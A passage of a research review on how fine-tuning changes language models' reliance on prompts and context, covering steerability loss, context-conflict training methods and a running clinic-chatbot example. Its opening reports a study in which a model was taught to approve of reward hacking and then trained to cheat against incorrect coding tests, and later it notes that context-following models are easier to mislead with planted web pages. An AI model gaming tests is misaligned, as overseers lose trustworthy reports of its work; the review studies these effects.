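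Jose and Stastny fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach it the same idea. The model passed the usual tests of belief. It described reward hacking favourably, maintained this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. They then taught it to cheat through reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests.

The model's four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained to cheat without the documents. If the model had treated cheating as acceptable, its other behaviour should have stayed much the same. Models told in their training prompts that cheating was acceptable scored about as low as models that never learned to cheat.

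SDF could influence later learning when it didn't have to override an existing association. In another experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, and models adopted those positions after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF is better at adding new associations than at breaking old ones, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

The main result comes from one model and concerns a claim about what is acceptable, so it may not hold for claims about doses or dates. The documents also taught the model how to cheat and made it misbehave somewhat more on one test before reinforcement learning began. Even so, a model can defend an implanted claim in every conversation while the older association still affects how it learns.

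## Do fine-tuned models also stop following instructions that go against their training?

A prompt can give a model a rule or a point of view as well as a fact. A user might ask for recipes without animal products, an answer with no bullet points, or an argument for a position the model wouldn't take on its own. In-context steerability is a model's ability to act on a perspective or rule stated in the prompt, including one its training disfavoured. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) showed in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that fine-tuning can almost eliminate this ability, at least on multiple-choice questions. Their models learned to favour one side of a disagreement about values and then chose that side even when told to choose the other.

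### Training towards one side of a disagreement

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions that each have two reasonable answers. They follow the psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which describes cultural differences along six dimensions. One dimension is comfort with uncertainty, and one of its questions is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

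Dierking and colleagues used SFT to train separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 for each side of each dimension. They tested checkpoints on questions left out of training, including every question about work or family. They used a neutral prompt to measure the model's default answer, and a steering prompt that described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. They counted a question as steerable only if the model gave each side's answer when told to, so a model that always chose the same answer would score zero.

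Default collapse and steerability loss are easy to confuse. Default collapse means that the model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective. Steerability loss means that the model stops following instructions to take another perspective. A model can have default collapse without steerability loss. For example, it might plan every trip in detail by default but still leave the itinerary open when asked.

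SFT made the models favor the trained side and also made them less likely to follow instructions that went against it. All three models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass over the data. Llama was steerable on 88% of questions before training, 27% after 48 updates (about a tenth of the first pass), and 0.9% after three passes. On the work and family questions, the trained side won 99% of the time by default and steerability was 1%, so the models had learned a general preference rather than just answers on particular topics. Each configuration had only one run, but the pattern appeared in all twelve Llama copies.

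Written answers changed more slowly than multiple-choice answers. Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options and had another model rate each response's agreement with a given side from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. Llama's default agreement with the trained side rose from 4.0 to 5.5 after 48 updates and to 6.1 by the end, although it had trained only on multiple choice. When told to argue for the opposing side, its agreement with that side fell from 6.28 before training to 5.94 after 48 updates and 5.12 at the end. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers followed the instruction to argue for the opposing side well for most of training and got worse only at the last two checkpoints.

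The same model can give different results on multiple-choice questions and in written answers. After 1,314 updates, Llama chose the trained side on almost every multiple-choice question regardless of its instructions, but its written answers still leaned slightly towards the side it was told to take, with a score of 4.89.

### How β magnifies a small preference

More training steps are one way to increase the pressure on a model. Dierking and colleagues also varied the penalty for leaving the starting model and the amount of disagreement in the training labels. For this they trained Llama with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to score answers from preference data and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Training maximises

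average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

This is the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model, but weighted by 1/β instead of β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which weights the penalty by β as usual, predicts that a weak penalty can push a model towards a few high-scoring outputs.

If the model could take any form, the best solution would be

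new probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / total

where the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two answers, training multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded one by exp(β × reward gap). Even a tiny gap therefore becomes a near-certainty if β is large enough.

The table applies this formula to two answers that start out equally likely. The reward gaps are medians from Dierking and colleagues' reward models for one side of the unequal-authority dimension. The researchers simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions.

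| β | Gap 0.01 (45% reversed) | Gap 0.23 (25% reversed) | Gap 0.42 (none reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 76% | 89% |
| 50 | 62% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The experiments roughly matched the formula. With unanimous labels, the share of questions on which Llama chose the trained side by default rose from 52% at β = 5 to 92% at β = 1,000. Reversing a quarter of the labels made no visible difference at β = 1,000, where the share was 93%. So a developer whose raters split three to one could end up with a model that almost always takes the majority's side. With 45% of the labels reversed, the share was 70%, well below what the formula gives for a gap of 0.01. One reason is that this reward model often scored the minority's answer higher, and a large β magnifies those mistakes too.

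The effect of β on steerability is less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell faster when β was larger. In written answers, the runs with small β ended up least steerable, with an average rating of 4.31 at β = 10 compared with 5.38 at β = 1,000.

The multiple-choice scores are also harder to trust here, because at β = 10 the model gave the two answer letters only 13% of its probability. The penalty compared only the relative probabilities of the two answers, so a small β didn't guarantee a model close to the original, and the penalty probably did little to stop the rest of the model's output from drifting.

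Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, separated the two effects most clearly. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every β tested, but its steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. A developer can therefore give a model a very strong default while keeping most of its ability to follow other instructions. Checking the default alone would not distinguish the β = 0.5 model from the β = 20 model.

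### Can't or won't?

A model that ignores an instruction may be unable to tell which answer the instruction calls for, or may be able to tell but choose the other answer anyway. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues described one side of a dimension and asked the model which of the two answers matched it, telling the model not to give its own preference. They counted a question as a "won't" failure if the model recognised both sides' answers but didn't follow both instructions, and as a "can't" failure if it neither recognised both answers nor followed both instructions.

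Most failures were of the "can't" kind. Recognition fell along with steerability, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition had failed. The researchers then trained the final Llama models only on recognition questions, with no steering prompts.

| Llama 3.1, new questions | Trained side by default | Recognised | Steerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 76% | 88% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
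| After recognition training | 90% | 94% | 95% |

The first default is 50% because it averages over copies about to be trained in opposite directions. Both abilities passed 90% after a few updates. Most copies kept their trained default, but in one copy it fell to 35%.

Dierking and colleagues caution that their recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, so some of the recovery may come from transfer between two closely related tasks. The written answers ease this concern a little, since their steering prompt was worded quite differently. Ratings for following instructions rose to 6.63, above the model's 6.28 before any training. But the judge rejected about 13% of these responses as unusable, including 79% of those from one copy.

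Saying that the model can't recognise the opposing side probably overstates what the test detected. One-sided training rewarded the model for choosing the same side's answer every time, and in the recognition test it chooses between the same kinds of answers. A habit of picking the trained side would look like a failure to recognise the other one. Llama's written answers could still lean towards the opposing side, which suggests that it had kept some grasp of that view. The quick recovery also resembles the evidence from chat templates and attention heads that fine-tuning often leaves an ability in place but makes the model use it less.

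Recognition and steerability don't always move together. In a second experiment, Dierking and colleagues used US survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Training towards one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%. The low starting scores make this a weaker test, but they show that a model can have trouble representing a group's views even before it is trained against them.

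### Base and instruct models

These experiments deliberately train a model toward one aim, whereas commercial post-training combines many. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of ordinary post-training by comparing the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish between two uses of examples in a prompt. Some examples draw out an ability the model already has, such as translation. Others supply new information that should change its answer, such as a person's earlier survey answers. Only the second kind tests steerability. The team collected more than 90 such tasks, including predicting a person's next survey answer and estimating an unknown distribution from a series of random numbers.

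On free-text tasks, the instruct model had a higher loss on the actual answers than its base model in 117 of 144 comparisons, tied in 25 and did better in 2. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, its accuracy was significantly lower in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in 7. On eight tests of general ability, by contrast, instruct models were more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. Instruct models could still learn from examples when the task had one right answer.

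Loss also penalises overconfidence, so it can make the damage look larger than it is. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10, roughly equivalent to cutting the typical probability of the right answer from 22% to under 2%. The instruct model's top answer was right nearly as often as before, but the model gave much less probability to the other answers. Llama's loss on the same task rose only from 1.57 to 1.76.

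Sorensen and colleagues tested the instruct models with several prompt formats and reported each model's best result, so an unsuitable chat template is less likely to explain their results. They suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for a few examples to override, or train models too heavily on tasks with a single answer, but they didn't test either explanation.

Their alternative training method, also called Spectrum Tuning, starts from the base model and changes what it practises:

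- Each training sequence contains a description of a task and then many examples from the same source, such as one person's survey answers, in random order.
- The model learns to predict only the answers, not the description or the questions.
- The data mostly consists of tasks with many valid answers, and training makes a single pass over it.

To predict the first answer, the model has to spread its probability over everything the description allows. It predicts each later answer better if it adjusts to the ones it has already seen.

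On tasks from new sources, the resulting models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. On free text, they mostly matched the base models. Starting from an instruct model worked almost as well. Its free-text loss was 5% higher than the standard recipe's, compared with 30% higher for instruct models without the extra training, so most of the harm from instruction tuning was reversible. But the models did worse than ordinary instruct models on general benchmarks and often missed precise requests, such as a reply in five words.

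Other results show that prompts can still steer a released model that has a strong default. In *DIAL* (2026), an instruction in the prompt raised Gemma 2 9B's average score across seven personality traits from 12.1 to 92.6 out of 100, and its score for "evil" from 0 to 99.5. Whether fine-tuning makes a model more or less likely to follow the prompt also depends on the model and the request. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that the instruct version of Llama 3.1 accommodated personal preferences in cultural dilemmas more than its base version did, with a smaller shift in Qwen.

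### Rules and false passages in the same test

Models also pick up conventions from fine-tuning, such as putting advice in a bulleted list. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions that require models to break such conventions. For one question, the model must list at least 23 high-protein foods without bullet points, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B replied with a numbered list. In another type of question, the model is given a false passage and must answer only from that passage, so the test covers conflicts over facts as well as conventions. The table shows some of the scores on the English questions.

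| Model | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers | Code without comments | Answers from a false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 68.4 | 78.9 | 82.9 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 30.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 57.9 | 58.4 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 21.7 | 21.9 | 85.4 | 51.9 |

All four models followed a false passage more often than they obeyed an unusual formatting rule or gave wrong answers on request. But they easily left comments out of code, so a rule isn't necessarily harder to follow than a false passage. Whether a model follows one kind of unusual instruction is also a weak predictor of whether it follows another.

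Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to fine-tuning, but they tested no base models, so they can't rule out other causes. Some tasks, such as adding the letter "b" to every word, are also hard for reasons unrelated to training habits. When the researchers sampled 32 responses per question and kept the best, four of five models scored close to 90 or higher, so the models could often comply but did so unreliably. Newer models do somewhat better in a single attempt. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with a best English score of 75.7 in the original study.

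### How much of this applies to facts?

The closest link between the findings on values and those on facts is in the training data. None of the one-sided training prompts contained an instruction that changed the right answer, so the models could answer them all correctly without learning to use such instructions. Similarly, models could answer Goyal and colleagues' redundant-context examples without using the context. Recognition training paired the same two options with each principle in turn, and the right choice depended on which principle the prompt stated. This makes its examples context-critical, and Spectrum Tuning's later answers also depend partly on what comes before them. This dependence may explain why both methods restored the use of context, although neither study tested this.

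The generalisation to new topics is harder to carry over to facts. A value such as avoiding uncertainty favours the same side in hundreds of different questions, so training can push the model in the same direction on all of them. Facts don't share a direction, so learning an old dose of ceftriaxone doesn't favour any particular dose of another drug. But a habit of answering from memory could spread from one fact to others, as it seemed to when Llama 2's answers about capitals shifted without any training on capitals.

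The timing also differs, because steerability fell almost from the start, without the early rise seen in context-parametric inversion. Llama could already follow either side on 88% of the value questions, so it had little room to improve, whereas Goyal and colleagues started with base models that still had to learn to use instructions.

Scepticism is also a weaker reason to ignore an instruction about values than to ignore a factual claim, because a request such as leaving an itinerary open can't be false. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes its chatbot on answers that always defer to the doctor, then changes the system prompt to give more weight to what patients want. If the chatbot keeps deferring, it isn't protecting anyone from a false claim. The same chatbot might still accept a new dose from a guideline, so the clinic would need to test changes in values and changes in facts separately.

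## What training keeps a model responsive to its context?

Removing training examples that a model can answer from memory helps preserve its reliance on context, but that isn't always practical, and researchers have tried several other remedies. Some change the training examples or how much each one counts, and others change which weights training can update. Most aim to stop a model from doing well in training by using memory alone.

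### Adding passages that contradict memory

The most direct remedy is to include counterfactual contexts in the training data. Longpre and colleagues did this by swapping names, and two methods from 2022, KAFT and DisentQA, also used counterfactual passages. The one-layer theory of context-parametric inversion suggests why this should help. If Chiang Mai replaces Bangkok in both the input [Bangkok, Thailand, capital] and the target answer, the stored fact supports a wrong answer, so training pushes attention towards the context instead of the subject.

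Goyal and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to two instruction collections, Alpaca and TULU, in amounts equal to 10% of Alpaca's size and 1% of TULU's. The model trained on the Alpaca mixture followed altered biographies noticeably more often, but the improvement with TULU was minimal, and context reliance kept declining. Neither mixture helped with the altered quotations, where the conflict comes from the user's request rather than from a document.

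The 10% mixture also cut accuracy on SQuAD's reading questions from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues say this is because the added examples discourage factual answers, and SQuAD's passages agree with the facts. But every SQuAD passage contains the answer, so a model that had learned to follow its passages should have done well. The trained model may instead have learned to avoid familiar answers, or picked up errors from clumsy substitutions. A clinic that trained its chatbot this way would need to check that it could still answer correctly from an unaltered guideline.

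### Rewarding the passage's answer over the learned one

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used counterfactual passages for preference training in *Context-DPO*. They took facts about popular subjects from the database Wikidata, had GPT-4 write a passage around each fact, and replaced the answer in the passage with a false one. Harder questions combine two to four facts. One asks who leads the English footballer Bobby Moore's country, with passages stating that Moore was American and that Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The preferred response reasons from the passages to Komšić, and the rejected response reasons from the real facts to Charles III.

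DPO compares the two responses:

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log p(preferred) − change in log p(rejected)])

Each change is measured relative to the starting model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training can reduce this loss by making the preferred response more likely or the rejected one less likely. The loss for SFT on the preferred responses has no term for the rejected ones. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer to single-fact questions. The special prompt presents the passage as an opinion and adds an instruction.

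| Model | Untrained | Special prompt | SFT | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Bi and colleagues report relative improvements of 35% to 280%. The 280% figure is for Qwen2, whose average rate across three sets of questions rose from about 19% to 63%.

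SFT added less than two points in every model. This fits other evidence that preference training on conflicts works better than SFT, but the comparison probably understates SFT. The SFT run may have changed the models very little, since they almost never matched the expected answer exactly, and neither did the untrained models. Context-DPO raised exact matches to between 11% and 65%.

The gains carried over to other tests. On Natural Questions passages with swapped answers, Context-DPO raised the rate at which models gave the passage's answer from 51–61% to 89–98%. The models also got better at answering questions after the prompt told them to treat a fact as changed, with accuracy rising by 5 to 21 points when the prompt included one worked example. These gains are broader than those Goyal and colleagues got from adding counterfactual passages, though neither test resembles the quotations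 they tested.

### Giving less weight to unfamiliar facts

In *KaFT*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025) left the training examples unchanged but varied how much each one counted in training. (This is a different method from the 2022 KAFT.) They used 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Before training, they put each question's options in ten different orders, sampled ten answers for each order, and used the share of right answers to measure how well the model already knew the fact. They then sorted the questions into four equal groups, from least to best known, and multiplied the groups' training losses by 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1.

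Training on the least-known questions alone seriously damaged Llama 3 8B. It averaged 27.2% on six medical tests, compared with 54.4% after training on the same number of random questions. Zhong and colleagues note that this version beat the others on test questions that the original model usually got wrong, scoring 28.9% against their 6% to 13%. But it scored between 25% and 29% on every group of test questions, including those that the other versions nearly always got right. Guessing among four options would give about the same result, so the model had probably not learned the missing facts.

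Four models scored 1.1 to 2.4 points higher when trained with KaFT than with ordinary SFT. KaFT requires sampling 100 answers per question before training, and developers have to choose the weights by hand.

The main tests had no passages, so these results aren't direct evidence about context reliance. When Zhong and colleagues write about conflicts with "context knowledge", they mean the content of the training data. KaFT might even weaken context reliance, because it gives full weight to the examples that a model could already answer from memory, which Goyal and colleagues removed.

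The two recipes are easier to reconcile if we separate training examples that include a passage from those that don't. The model can only memorise an unfamiliar fact when there is no passage, but including one makes the same fact a context-critical example, which trains the model to use the passage. If that is right, a clinic should train on revised doses with the guideline attached and be wary of training on them as questions and answers alone. Neither group tested this combination.

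### Two documents for each question

Xu and colleagues proved that when each training question comes with only one document, a model that has memorised the answers can fit the data as well as one that reads the document. Adding more questions with one document each doesn't help.

Training on each question twice, once with each of two documents that support different answers, keeps a model responsive to its context. A model that uses only the question has to divide its probability between the two answers, so its average loss can't go below log 2, or about 0.69, and it can get at most half of the answers right. With K documents supporting K different answers, the minimum loss is log K and the maximum accuracy is 1/K.

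For example, suppose one model's score for the original answer gets 2 points from memory and 1 from the document, while another model's gets all 3 from the document. Once training includes the rival document, the first model's average loss is 0.68 and the second's is 0.05.

Xu and colleagues call their remedy Evidence-Paired OPD (on-policy distillation):

1. They edit the fact that decides an answer, update every sentence that depends on it, and check that nothing in the document still supports the original answer.
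2. They put both versions in the same training batch. The student writes a response to each, and the teacher, reading the same version, supplies its own probabilities at every token.
3. They add a penalty unless the student favours each document's answer over the rival answer by a set margin.

For each document, the penalty is

max(0, 0.2 − score of its own answer + score of the rival answer)

where a score is the average log probability per token. If the student scores the right answer at −0.5 and the rival at −0.6, the gap is only 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1.

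| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, altered paper | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| SFT on answers, one document | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| SFT on answers, two documents | 50.5% | 42.0% | 25.3% |
| Distillation, one document | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation, two documents, no margin | 52.1% | 38.5% | 27.2% |
| Distillation, two documents and margin | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |

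Across two datasets and two student sizes, the full method recovered 54% to 66% of the accuracy that distillation had taken away on altered documents, and kept 80% to 85% of the gain on original ones. It helped most on the quarter of questions where the student had strongly favoured the original answer before training. On those questions, bypass fell from 49% to 35%, compared with 29% in the base model. Even with the full method, the student follows altered documents less than it did before training.

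With the second document but no margin, the student repeated the original answer less often, but it was no better at finding the new one. Pairing didn't seem to help SFT either, which did slightly worse on altered papers with two documents than with one. The theory wouldn't predict this. The difference is small and could be chance, but it suggests the margin matters at least as much as the pairing.

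The main drawback of pairing is the work of editing and carefully checking a second document for every training question. Pointing out the critical passage to the teacher gave better results, but it also takes work on every question.

### Marking the examples that need their context

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* offers a method for developers who have only a large collection of ordinary conversations, with no separate documents to edit. Wang and colleagues look for responses that draw heavily on the user's text and add a special token, which they call a context-dependency indicator, to the instructions that prompted those responses. After fine-tuning, the user can add the same token to a prompt when the answer should come from the text provided.

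To choose the examples, they measure attention in one middle layer of a fine-tuned model:

score = the average, over the response's tokens, of the largest share of attention that any head gives to the user's messages

If a response has three tokens and those shares are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, its score is 0.67. The threshold was 0.6, so this example would get the marker. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM passed.

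Wang and colleagues calculated all the scores with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and also used them to mark the data for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. But the larger models may have learned in training many answers that TinyLlama could only get from the context.

They fine-tuned these three models on each of the three collections, with and without the marker. The marker improved SQuAD scores in all nine comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. It helped much more in some tests of finding a sentence hidden in a long text, especially where the model did poorly after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT found 34% of the hidden sentence's key words without the marker and 70% with it.

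That model also had the largest drop in general chat quality, from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10 on the MT-Bench test. Chat quality fell in two other comparisons and rose in the remaining six. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to associate the marker with unrelated features of the marked examples, such as their style, particularly when there are few marked examples.

None of these tests involved a conflict between the text and the model's memory, so they show better reading but not greater trust in the text. The marked models were also tested only with the marker, so it is unknown how well they read without it. A clinic that fine-tunes its own model could have its software add the marker whenever it attaches a guideline.

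### Training only part of the attention

Other remedies limit which weights can change instead of altering the data. Goyal and colleagues expected the model to memorise facts in its value matrices during fine-tuning, so they trained only the query and key matrices, which control where each head attends. The model then followed the context more often when it contained invented world events, but not when it contained altered biographies or quotations, and this training could lower its benchmark scores.

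Their theory may explain why this helped so little. In the one-layer model, attention shifts towards the context and then back even when the value matrix never changes. Freezing that matrix removes only the extra shift that comes from memorising answers.

Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, give what looks like the opposite advice, which is to freeze the query and key matrices and train the value matrix. They analysed linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to solve exactly. The model has to predict a number y from a list of d numbers x, using a hidden rule:

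y = θ · x + noise

During pretraining, θ changes from prompt to prompt, and the model infers it from examples of x and y. Fine-tuning then teaches the model one rule, θ₀, using prompts without examples. The table shows the average squared error given by the paper's formulas with d = 5, a noise variance of 0.1, and a rule that contributes a variance of 1. The lowest possible error is 0.10. "Many examples" means the limit as the number of examples goes to infinity, and the opposite rule is −θ₀.

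| Weights trained | No examples, trained rule | Many examples, trained rule | Many examples, opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All attention weights | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix, also training with examples | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Full fine-tuning teaches a model the new rule perfectly but ruins its ability to use examples in its context, even examples of that same rule. The pretrained query and key matrices contain the method for comparing a new input with the examples. Freezing these matrices during fine-tuning preserves that method, and the value matrix can still store most of the new rule.

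Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 3B, which they fine-tuned to answer humanities questions without examples. Full fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on prompts that included seven examples, but training only the value matrices preserved it. Adding examples to the training prompts raised accuracy with examples on humanities questions but lowered it on science and mathematics.

The two pieces of advice differ because Lee and colleagues wanted to store a new task in the weights without damaging in-context learning, while Goyal and colleagues wanted to avoid storing facts that could compete with a passage. The two groups also measured different abilities, with the first testing whether a model can learn a rule from many examples and the second testing whether it accepts one passage that contradicts a known fact.

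The opposite rule comes closest to a knowledge conflict, because the examples contradict what fine-tuning taught. The value-only model handled it well, but it had unlimited examples, whereas a new dose may appear only once in a guideline. Finding out which matrices to freeze would require training both versions on the same data and giving them both kinds of test. Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiments don't answer this, because they compared attention as a whole with the MLPs.

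### Practising with examples in the prompt

In-context fine-tuning puts solved examples in each training prompt, so the model learns both the task and how to use the examples. A clinic could fine-tune a chatbot this way and later add corrected answers to the prompt without retraining it. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrast Matters* that the result depends on how closely the examples resemble the question.

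They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian and Tamil. Two test sets for each language gave 32 configurations. Each training prompt contained up to five translated sentences, which they chose in one of three ways:

- **Random examples.** The models gained almost nothing from a closely related example at test time. With such an example in the prompt, they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples at all.
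- **Similar examples.** The models used close matches well but did worse when there were none. They also sometimes copied an example instead of translating. Given a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials, one model replied in Lithuanian that each tablet contains 121.3 mg of lactose, which was the translation of a different sentence in the prompt.
- **Contrasting examples.** Half of the prompts had random examples, a quarter had the most similar ones, and a quarter had one example chosen for its similarity among random ones. In about a tenth of the random and similar prompts, Malu and colleagues also replaced one example with a paraphrase of the target sentence and its correct translation. These models were among the best at every level of similarity.

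Tests during training showed how the first two approaches fail. Models trained with random examples used context steadily less as training went on, while those trained with similar examples learned less of the task in their weights. To test for blind copying, the researchers paired the translations in the prompt with the wrong sentences. The models trained with similar examples copied unrelated translations more than the others did.

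The model rarely needs random examples to produce the right translation, so training with them does little to teach it to use examples. Training with only similar examples does little to teach it to distinguish relevant examples from irrelevant ones. Training with a mixture of random and similar examples avoids both problems.

It's less clear that contrast within a single prompt matters. When Malu and colleagues removed the paraphrases from their method, a simple mixture of prompts with all-random examples and prompts with all-similar examples did just as well. The paraphrases improved results with very similar examples, but some of those test prompts also contained a paraphrase with the right translation, much like the training prompts. Paraphrasing 5,000 sentences took a commercial model only about 1.2 hours.

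None of the ordinary prompts contradicted what the models had learned in training, so the study shows only how to preserve a model's use of relevant examples. A clinic would still need to test whether a corrected dose in the prompt could override an outdated one the model had learned.

### When the document is wrong

Training a model to follow its context also makes it easier to mislead. Context-DPO shows this most clearly because its training passages are deliberately false. On single-fact questions, Qwen2 gave the passage's answer 50 percentage points more often after training, and its rate of true answers fell from 43.3% to 11.6%. Bi and colleagues count both changes as improvements, which makes sense if someone has already checked the documents the model is given.

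They also found that the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, moved by at most about 2 points, and concluded that the training doesn't harm factual accuracy. But TruthfulQA's questions come without a passage, so the scores show that the models kept their knowledge but don't test whether they would rely on it over a false document.

Qwen2's figures give a rough idea of when the trade-off is worthwhile, assuming the model treats true passages the same way as false ones. Training adds about 50 correct answers per 100 conflicts where the document is right and memory is wrong, and loses about 32 per 100 where the document is wrong and memory is right. It therefore helps overall if the document is right in more than about 39% of conflicts. A clinic's own guidelines should easily exceed that threshold, but web pages that an attacker has planted would not. This calculation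 also treats a missed update and a dangerous dose as equally bad, though a clinic might consider one worse than the other.

Evidence-paired distillation has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee true answers when the evidence is false or adversarial. In both methods, the right answer always comes from the document, so the model is never trained to reject one and can't learn to judge whether a source is reliable. Training pairs could also vary the source's reliability, for instance by putting the same new dose in an official guideline and in an anonymous forum post, with a different right response to each.

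Wang and colleagues' marker gives operators a cruder form of control. An operator could choose to add it only to prompts that contain a trusted document, but the marker applies to everything the user has sent. If a conversation contained both a trusted guideline and a malicious web page, the model would probably rely more on both.

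## Can a specialised model in use be corrected by prompting alone?

Better training can't help a clinic that already runs a finished chatbot and can change only its prompt. Whether a prompt is enough depends largely on which of four corrections the clinic wants to make:

- **A changed fact.** The recommended dose of ceftriaxone is now 500 mg, and the new guideline is in the prompt.
- **A changed rule.** The chatbot must now ask about allergies before it suggests a drug.
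- **A changed output format.** Each answer must now show its reasoning before the recommendation.
- **A request to distrust training.** The prompt warns that some of what the model learned is out of date, but doesn't give the new information.

A prompt can often correct a fact if it supplies the replacement, but not reliably enough to skip testing. A warning alone is the least promising approach. Slocum and colleagues found that models mostly kept their implanted beliefs after a warning but often dropped them after reading a full account of the truth. Fine-tuning can also badly damage a model's ability to follow rules and formats, and the usual task score doesn't reveal this.

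### Good task scores can hide worse instruction-following

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) measured this damage on real business tasks in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used datasets from four customers of their employer, Baseten, which sells model services. The datasets are labelled security, leasing, support and docs. They fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama models on 5,000 examples for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Each number of epochs was a separate run with its own complete learning-rate schedule.

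They tracked validation loss (the loss on held-out examples), a task score from an evaluation built with the customer, and accuracy on IFEval. IFEval is a public test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as writing a letter entirely in lowercase.

Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose in every run, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The task score held steady or improved through eight epochs. IFEval accuracy fell in about half the cases, most steeply on tasks with many instructions. Qwen3-8B scored 78% before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on the support data, it scored 73% at two epochs and 34% at eight.

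A customer who looked only at the task score would have no reason to reject the eight-epoch model, because that score measures how well the model does its trained task under the instructions used in training. The problem would appear only when the customer changed those instructions.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that even a little fine-tuning causes most of the loss, and that extra epochs add to it. The support figures don't fit this conclusion well, since accuracy fell 5 points over the first two epochs and 39 over the next six.

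IFEval accuracy fell by about as much with LoRA as without it. Even with larger datasets of 10,000 or 15,000 examples, accuracy was lower after four epochs than after one in ten of twelve comparisons, by 15 points on average, although each test used only 50 prompts.

The learning rate schedule seems to matter as well as the number of epochs. In an eight-epoch run on the support data, the researchers kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it towards the end. IFEval accuracy finished at 15%, compared with 39% for the usual schedule. This was a single run, but it suggests that a high learning rate late in training causes some of the harm.

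These results are only indirect evidence about changed rules and formats. IFEval's prompts have little to do with leasing or customer support, so a model might follow a formatting rule there and still ignore one on the kind of questions it trained on, where its trained behaviour is strongest. Dierking and colleagues saw a similar failure when their models stopped following instructions that conflicted with their training. IFEval also includes no documents that contradict what a model learned, so it can't show whether the extra epochs made facts harder to correct.

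Fine-tuning can also make a model less sensitive to the wording of an instruction, which is useful when the meaning stays the same. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) used one fixed instruction to train models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then measured how much their performance varied across paraphrases of that instruction. The variation fell by 54% to 71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with no clear change at 8 billion. But a model that ignored its instructions would also give steady results across paraphrases. A clinic would need to know how a model responds to instructions that change the right answer, which Choi didn't test.

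### One pass over short answers

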